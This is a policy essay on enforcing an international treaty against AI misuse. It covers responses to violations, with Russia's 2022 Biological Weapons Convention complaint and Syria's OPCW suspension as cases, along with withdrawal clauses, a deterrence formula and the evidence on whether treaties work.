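Britain is trying something like this with an AI Biosecurity Lab, which its government announced in autumn 2026 with £100 million of public money. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, which reprints the announcement, says OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million, mostly in credits and access to their models. The lab is supposed to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. The wider package includes £60 million for a National Cyber Shield that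 will use AI agents, and £70 million for a centre that looks for weaknesses in important networks, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*.

The argument is stronger for cyber-attack than for biology. If a restricted model finds a flaw in a widely used program, engineers can often write a fix within days and send it to millions of computers. Operators can disconnect a system until the fix arrives. The British government recently took some websites offline as a precaution after researchers found critical flaws in the programming language PHP. Eastern Eye reported no successful attacks at that point.

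Biological defence takes longer. Even at record speed, the first Covid-19 vaccines were approved almost a year after the virus's genetic sequence was published. A four-month lead would be too short to produce an approved vaccine against a new pathogen, but it could help with work useful against many diseases, such as better methods for detecting outbreaks. Supporters of limits therefore need either a longer delay for biology or defences that are already in place when the four months end.

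The value of the lead also depends on who gets access. A treaty that reserved restricted models for defenders in the countries that built them would leave other members exposed when the open-weight version arrived. Poorer countries would have good reason to ask for early access as a condition of joining. They would also need help using it, because a hospital that installs software updates once a year gains little from a four-month warning.

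## What happens after a violation

Evidence that a state has broken a treaty helps only if other states act on it. They can respond in seven main ways under existing treaties and general international law, but a determined government can obstruct most of these.

| Response | What it involves | What can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | The accuser asks for an explanation, privately or at a meeting of the parties | Any party, if the meeting works by consensus |
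| Investigation | Outside experts collect and judge evidence | The accused state, by refusing access, or members of the body that must order it |
| Complaint | A party asks the UN Security Council to act | Any permanent member's veto, or fewer than nine votes in favour |
| Loss of treaty rights | The parties suspend a violator's vote or other benefits | A large enough minority of the parties |
| Countermeasures | A victim stops performing a duty it owes the violator | Doubt about who was responsible |
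| Sanctions | States restrict trade, finance or travel | A veto in the Security Council, or a single member state in the European Union |
| Withdrawal | A state leaves the treaty | Usually nothing, after a notice period |

The order of complaint and investigation can vary. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, the complaint comes first, because the convention leaves it to the Security Council to start an investigation. The UN Secretary-General can also send investigators, but only when someone has allegedly used a biological weapon.

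### Russia's 2022 complaint

Soon after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, it claimed that the United States was developing biological weapons in Ukrainian laboratories. *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation* (Zanders, 2023) describes this as the escalation of a quieter campaign that had lasted about a decade. Izumi Nakamitsu told the Security Council in March that the UN knew of no such programme.

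In June Russia sent both governments written questions under Article V of the convention, which obliges parties to consult each other about problems. It also requested a formal consultative meeting, which took place in Geneva from 5 to 9 September. Eighty-nine states parties attended. States had held only one such meeting before, in 1997, when Cuba claimed that an American aircraft had released crop-eating insects.

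Ukraine and the United States answered Russia's allegations in Geneva. A few states supported Russia, while most of the others rejected its claims or avoided taking a clear position. The meeting ended without consensus (UN News, 2022). Consensus was very unlikely because Russia and the United States could each block a finding against itself.

On 24 October Russia complained to the Security Council under Article VI, which no state had done before. According to Security Council Report's *Ukraine* (2022), Russia argued that the two governments had not given the "necessary explanations". Its draft resolution would have set up a commission of all 15 Council members to investigate and report by 30 November.

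The Council voted on 2 November. Russia and China supported the draft; the United States, Britain and France opposed it; and the other ten members abstained. The draft needed nine votes, so it would have failed even if no member had a veto.

The United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint Concerning Non-Compliance of Biological Weapons* (2022) records the abstaining members' reasons. Mexico, Ireland and Albania said that Russia had not produced credible evidence. Mexico added that no commission could do the work in 28 days. Norway objected that the country making the complaint had also written the resolution. The United Arab Emirates wanted members to agree first on what should trigger an investigation. China replied that Russia's questions deserved answers and that a fair investigation could settle them.

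Article 27(3) of the UN Charter should limit the veto in such cases, because it requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Security Council votes on settling that dispute peacefully. Council members have largely ignored the rule since 1960, and neither Russia nor the United States abstained in 2022. If both had abstained, the draft would have had one vote in favour.

Because the evidence was so weak, the case does not show how the Council would treat a well-supported complaint. But the United States could have vetoed even a well-supported one. The two countries with the leading AI developers both have a veto, so a treaty on AI misuse that copied Article VI could not be used against either of them without its consent.

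The failed complaint also had few consequences for Russia. Russia took the allegations to the convention's review conference that December and, according to SIPRI, continued to make them in 2023. India and Brazil concluded that the convention needs a binding verification system. An AI treaty could have a panel of experts first judge whether the evidence justifies an investigation. It could also borrow the voting rule for challenge inspections, under which an investigation goes ahead unless a large majority votes to stop it.

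### Syria's loss of its voting rights

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a suspected sarin attack on a Damascus suburb killed more than 1,000 people. It did so under American and Russian pressure, to avoid Western military strikes. The Security Council warned that it would impose measures if Syria broke the deal. The OPCW (2026) has verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria declared.

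As chemical attacks in Syria continued, the Security Council created a team of UN and OPCW experts in 2015 to identify those responsible. The team blamed the Syrian government for several attacks with chlorine and one with sarin. Russia and China vetoed sanctions in February 2017. Later that year, Russia vetoed three attempts to extend the team's mandate, which ended in November.

The convention's members then used their own procedures, in which nobody has a veto:

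- In June 2018 they gave the OPCW the power to identify attackers.
- In April 2020 its new team found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used sarin twice and chlorine once in the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. The chlorine attack hit a hospital.
- In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and sites behind those attacks, disclose any remaining weapons and correct its original declaration.
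- In April 2021, after Syria had done none of these things, the conference of states parties suspended some of its rights.

Asharq Al-Awsat reported that the conference voted 87 to 15 for the suspension, with 34 abstentions. The motion needed two thirds of the votes cast for or against, and it got 85%. If abstentions had counted, it would have got 64% and failed.

Syria could no longer vote, stand for election to the Executive Council or hold office in the organisation. It could still attend meetings and kept all its duties. The convention does not allow members to expel a state, which is sensible because expulsion would end the inspectors' right to visit. i24NEWS's *OPCW restores Syria's voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* calls the suspension "largely symbolic". In November 2023 the conference went a little further and recommended that members stop supplying Syria with certain chemicals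 and equipment.

Syria's conduct changed only after rebels overthrew Assad. The OPCW has been in the country continuously since October 2025, and in June 2026 the new government added weapons and sites to the old declaration. But 19 of the 26 issues that inspectors had raised were still open at the end of that month, according to *The Restoration of Syria’s Institutional Rights in the Organisation for the Prohibition* by Abdulghany, who heads the Syrian Network for Human Rights.

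Syria had therefore not met the original conditions for getting its rights back. But in November 2025 the conference had let the Executive Council decide whether to restore them based on progress instead. The OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) says that this "does not create any precedent for the future". On 9 July 2026 the Council restored Syria's rights by consensus and approved plans to destroy some of the newly declared stockpile. A day earlier, the United States had announced that it would take Syria off its list of state sponsors of terrorism, according to Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). Courts can still try the people who ordered the attacks.

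The suspension came four years after the attacks it punished and probably had little influence on Assad, who was fighting for survival and had little use for a vote in The Hague. It did give the next government something to regain, and restoring the vote early rewarded real cooperation. A future violator will probably ask for the same leniency, regardless of the decision's wording on precedent.

A treaty on AI misuse could copy the majority vote but use it to take away a more valuable right. For example, a violator could lose early access to the restricted models that other members use for defence.

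### Countermeasures and sanctions

A victim can also take countermeasures without asking an international body. A countermeasure is an act that would normally break international law but is lawful because it responds to another state's breach. If one country's intelligence service used AI agents to disable another's ports in violation of a treaty, the victim might suspend the landing rights it had promised the attacker's airlines. Under the general law on state responsibility, the victim must first ask the attacker to stop. The countermeasure must also be proportionate, must not involve force, and must end once the attacker complies and repairs the damage.

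A victim that takes countermeasures against the wrong country commits a breach of its own, so doubts about who was responsible are a particular problem after a cyber-attack. States disagree about whether countries that were not attacked may take countermeasures to help the victim. Without such help, a small state has few obligations it could suspend that would matter to a large one.

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties also lets parties suspend the violated treaty itself after a serious breach. Under an interdependent treaty, each party may suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes every party's position. Suspension is a credible threat when two rivals have promised not to attack each other's nuclear command systems. It makes no sense for biological weapons, because one country's secret programme would not become less dangerous if its neighbours started their own.

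Many unfriendly responses to a violation break no rule and so need no legal justification. After the Salisbury poisoning in 2018, more than 20 countries expelled over 100 Russian diplomats. The United States also imposed sanctions under a 1991 law on chemical and biological weapons. The European Union has been able to impose sanctions over cyber-attacks since 2019, but all its members must agree.

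Sanctions also harm the countries that impose them. A government may hesitate to punish a violator that supplies its medicines or buys its exports, which makes the largest economies the hardest to punish.

### Leaving a treaty

A state may withdraw from a treaty as a last response to another party's violation, or to escape limits it has itself violated. When the United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty over a Russian missile, it also released Russia from the limit that Russia had allegedly broken.

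*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how nine arms control and environmental treaties can end. None sets criteria for when it should end, such as proof that the danger has passed. Some have a fixed term, and most let a state leave after giving notice. Several weapons treaties also require the departing state to explain which "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests, but the state decides for itself whether its interests are endangered.

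| Treaty | Notice period | Who has used the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | 3 months | Nobody |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months | North Korea |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 6 months | United States |
| Paris Agreement | 1 year | United States, twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 1 year | Nobody |
| Washington Naval Treaty | 2 years | Japan |

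(Finke gives six months for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but its Article X says three.)

North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993 and suspended the announcement one day before it took effect. In 2003 it claimed it needed to give only one more day's notice. Many other parties still regard the withdrawal as invalid, but North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

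Under the Vienna Convention, a state generally cannot leave a treaty that has no exit clause unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A state can also invoke a fundamental change of circumstances, but only under strict conditions. Finke warns that if drafters leave out an exit clause, a government that cannot leave lawfully may be more likely to violate the treaty. It may also refuse to join in the first place.

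For a limit on training computation, Finke recommends four months' notice. The fastest-built leading AI data centre so far took about that long to construct, so members would have some time to react if a country outside the agreement began building one. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements that Koremenos and Nau analysed in 2010. Finke's agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If members could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

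A treaty on misuse should have prohibitions with no end date, as the Biological Weapons Convention does, because helping someone build a biological weapon will not become acceptable after five years. The capability thresholds in its annex should still be reviewed regularly. Finke also thinks that limits based directly on dangerous capabilities might not need conditions for relaxing them.

A government could use the four-month notice period to prepare a dangerous open-weight model, then publish it the day after leaving the treaty. The treaty could at least require a departing state to return any restricted models it had received as a member. Under the Vienna Convention, a state that leaves is still responsible for its earlier violations.

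### When cheating pays

The threat of these responses deters a government only if punishment is likely enough and costly enough. Suppose a state gains G if it cheats and escapes punishment, and loses L if other states catch and punish it. If p is the chance that they do, cheating pays on average when:

> (1 − p)G > pL

Adding pG to both sides gives G > p(G + L). To deter the state, p must therefore be higher than G/(G + L).

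As an illustration, let the gain from unpunished cheating (G) be 10 and the loss if punished (L) be 40. Cheating then brings an average loss only if the chance of punishment is above 10/50, or 20%. Suppose other states have a 70% chance of detecting the violation, then a 50% chance of establishing who did it, and then a 30% chance of agreeing on a response. The chance of all three is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 10.5%, so cheating would bring the state an average gain of 0.895 × 10 − 0.105 × 40, or 4.75.

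In this example, better inspections alone could not solve the problem, because even certain detection would raise p only to 15%. Raising the chance of an agreed response from 30% to 58% would be enough, even if detection and attribution did not improve. Without that increase, the penalty would have to rise from 40 to more than 85. Syria's case fits this pattern. Investigators had named the government by 2016, but states took until 2021 to agree on even a mild penalty.

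The formula assumes that punishment cancels the gain, but a state that has stolen a jet engine design still has it after sanctions begin. If the state keeps its gain either way, the threshold becomes G/L, which is 25% here. The formula also treats cheating as a single decision, while governments deal with each other for decades and may value their reputation. G is not fixed either, because a government that suspects its rival of cheating has more reason to cheat.

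False accusations weaken deterrence. If a state faces a chance p of punishment when it cheats and q when it complies, gains G by cheating unpunished, and loses L when punished, it does better by cheating when (1 − p)G > (p − q)L. The closer q is to p, the larger L must be to deter cheating, and if innocent states are punished as often as guilty ones, no penalty will deter it.

The formula assumes that a government chooses to cheat. In 1993 the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that most violations have other causes, such as unclear rules or a lack of money and staff. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 that states often comply because treaties mostly ask for what they would have done anyway, and that more demanding treaties need enforcement.

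Both arguments apply to AI misuse. A poor country that fails to license its DNA suppliers probably needs inspectors and training more than sanctions. By contrast, a government that secretly gives a model to another country's weapons programme is breaking the treaty deliberately.

### The evidence on whether treaties work

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reports a search for every quantitative study of the effects of treaties with more than two parties, which found 224. It combines the results of 82 of these studies by converting them to a common statistical scale. The treaties concerned the environment, human rights, humanitarian problems, maritime matters, security, and trade and finance.

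Only the treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. In the other five fields, the review looked at complaints, oversight, transparency and enforcement as ways of holding states to their promises, and only enforcement was associated with better results. In an interview with Nautilus, enforcement was described as the power of a court, committee or other legal authority to impose a specific consequence. Syria's suspension would count as enforcement by that description.

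In their brief for policymakers, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman conclude that new treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement. They also report that treaties negotiated in smaller groups seemed to do better, perhaps because large groups weaken a text until everyone can accept it.

The evidence does not fully support such a firm conclusion. States probably accept enforcement most readily when they already intend to comply, so treaties with penalties might have outperformed the others even without the penalties. A treaty can also work in ways no one can measure, because researchers cannot observe the biological weapons that governments decided not to build. Poirier and Hoffman themselves say the quality and breadth of the evidence must improve.

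The review also left out treaties between two countries, which include some of the closest precedents, such as the INF Treaty. It would leave out an agreement between only the United States and China for the same reason. The review found that oversight had no clear effect by itself, but this doesn't show that inspections are useless, because a committee needs evidence to punish a violator fairly. The safest conclusion for an AI treaty is that reports and complaints should lead to a definite consequence.

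### Rewards for compliance

States can also reward a government for keeping its promises. Under the Montreal Protocol, a fund has helped developing countries since 1991 to pay for replacing the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Members also penalize states outside the agreement by restricting trade with them in those chemicals. Every UN member has joined.

A treaty on AI misuse could offer members access to each other's markets, to computing power or to restricted models for defence. Scher and colleagues suggest offering security and access to AI infrastructure to states that join their proposed agreement, and using economic sanctions on those that need more persuasion. Villalobos and Maas cite the 2022 review in support of economic incentives. The review found that trade treaties work, which is weaker evidence that market access would make a security treaty work.

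Rewards have one clear advantage over sanctions because members can agree in advance to stop them automatically. In the example above, the chance of detecting a violation and identifying the state responsible was 35%, before anyone had to agree on a response. If access to AI services ended at that point, the violator would have to lose only about 19 for the treaty to deter cheating, compared with more than 85 under a penalty that states must first negotiate. The treaty would still need an independent body to decide who was responsible, because otherwise members would dispute that finding instead of the response.

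North Korea shows how a reward can fail. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium production in return for two nuclear power reactors and 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year. The freeze held for eight years, but the reactors fell far behind schedule. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and the oil deliveries stopped. Each side could say that the other had broken the deal first. North Korea restarted its plutonium programme and left the Non-Proliferation Treaty soon afterwards.

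Using AI services as a reward has further problems. Free open-weight models reduce the value of access to closed ones. A capable model could help the recipient do what the treaty forbids, so the provider would have to monitor how the recipient uses it. A government may also be unwilling to run its hospitals on a service that a foreign committee can switch off.

The reward would matter most to countries without leading AI companies, and much less to the United States and China, which would each want something the other controls. China, for example, wants the advanced American chips that Washington restricts.
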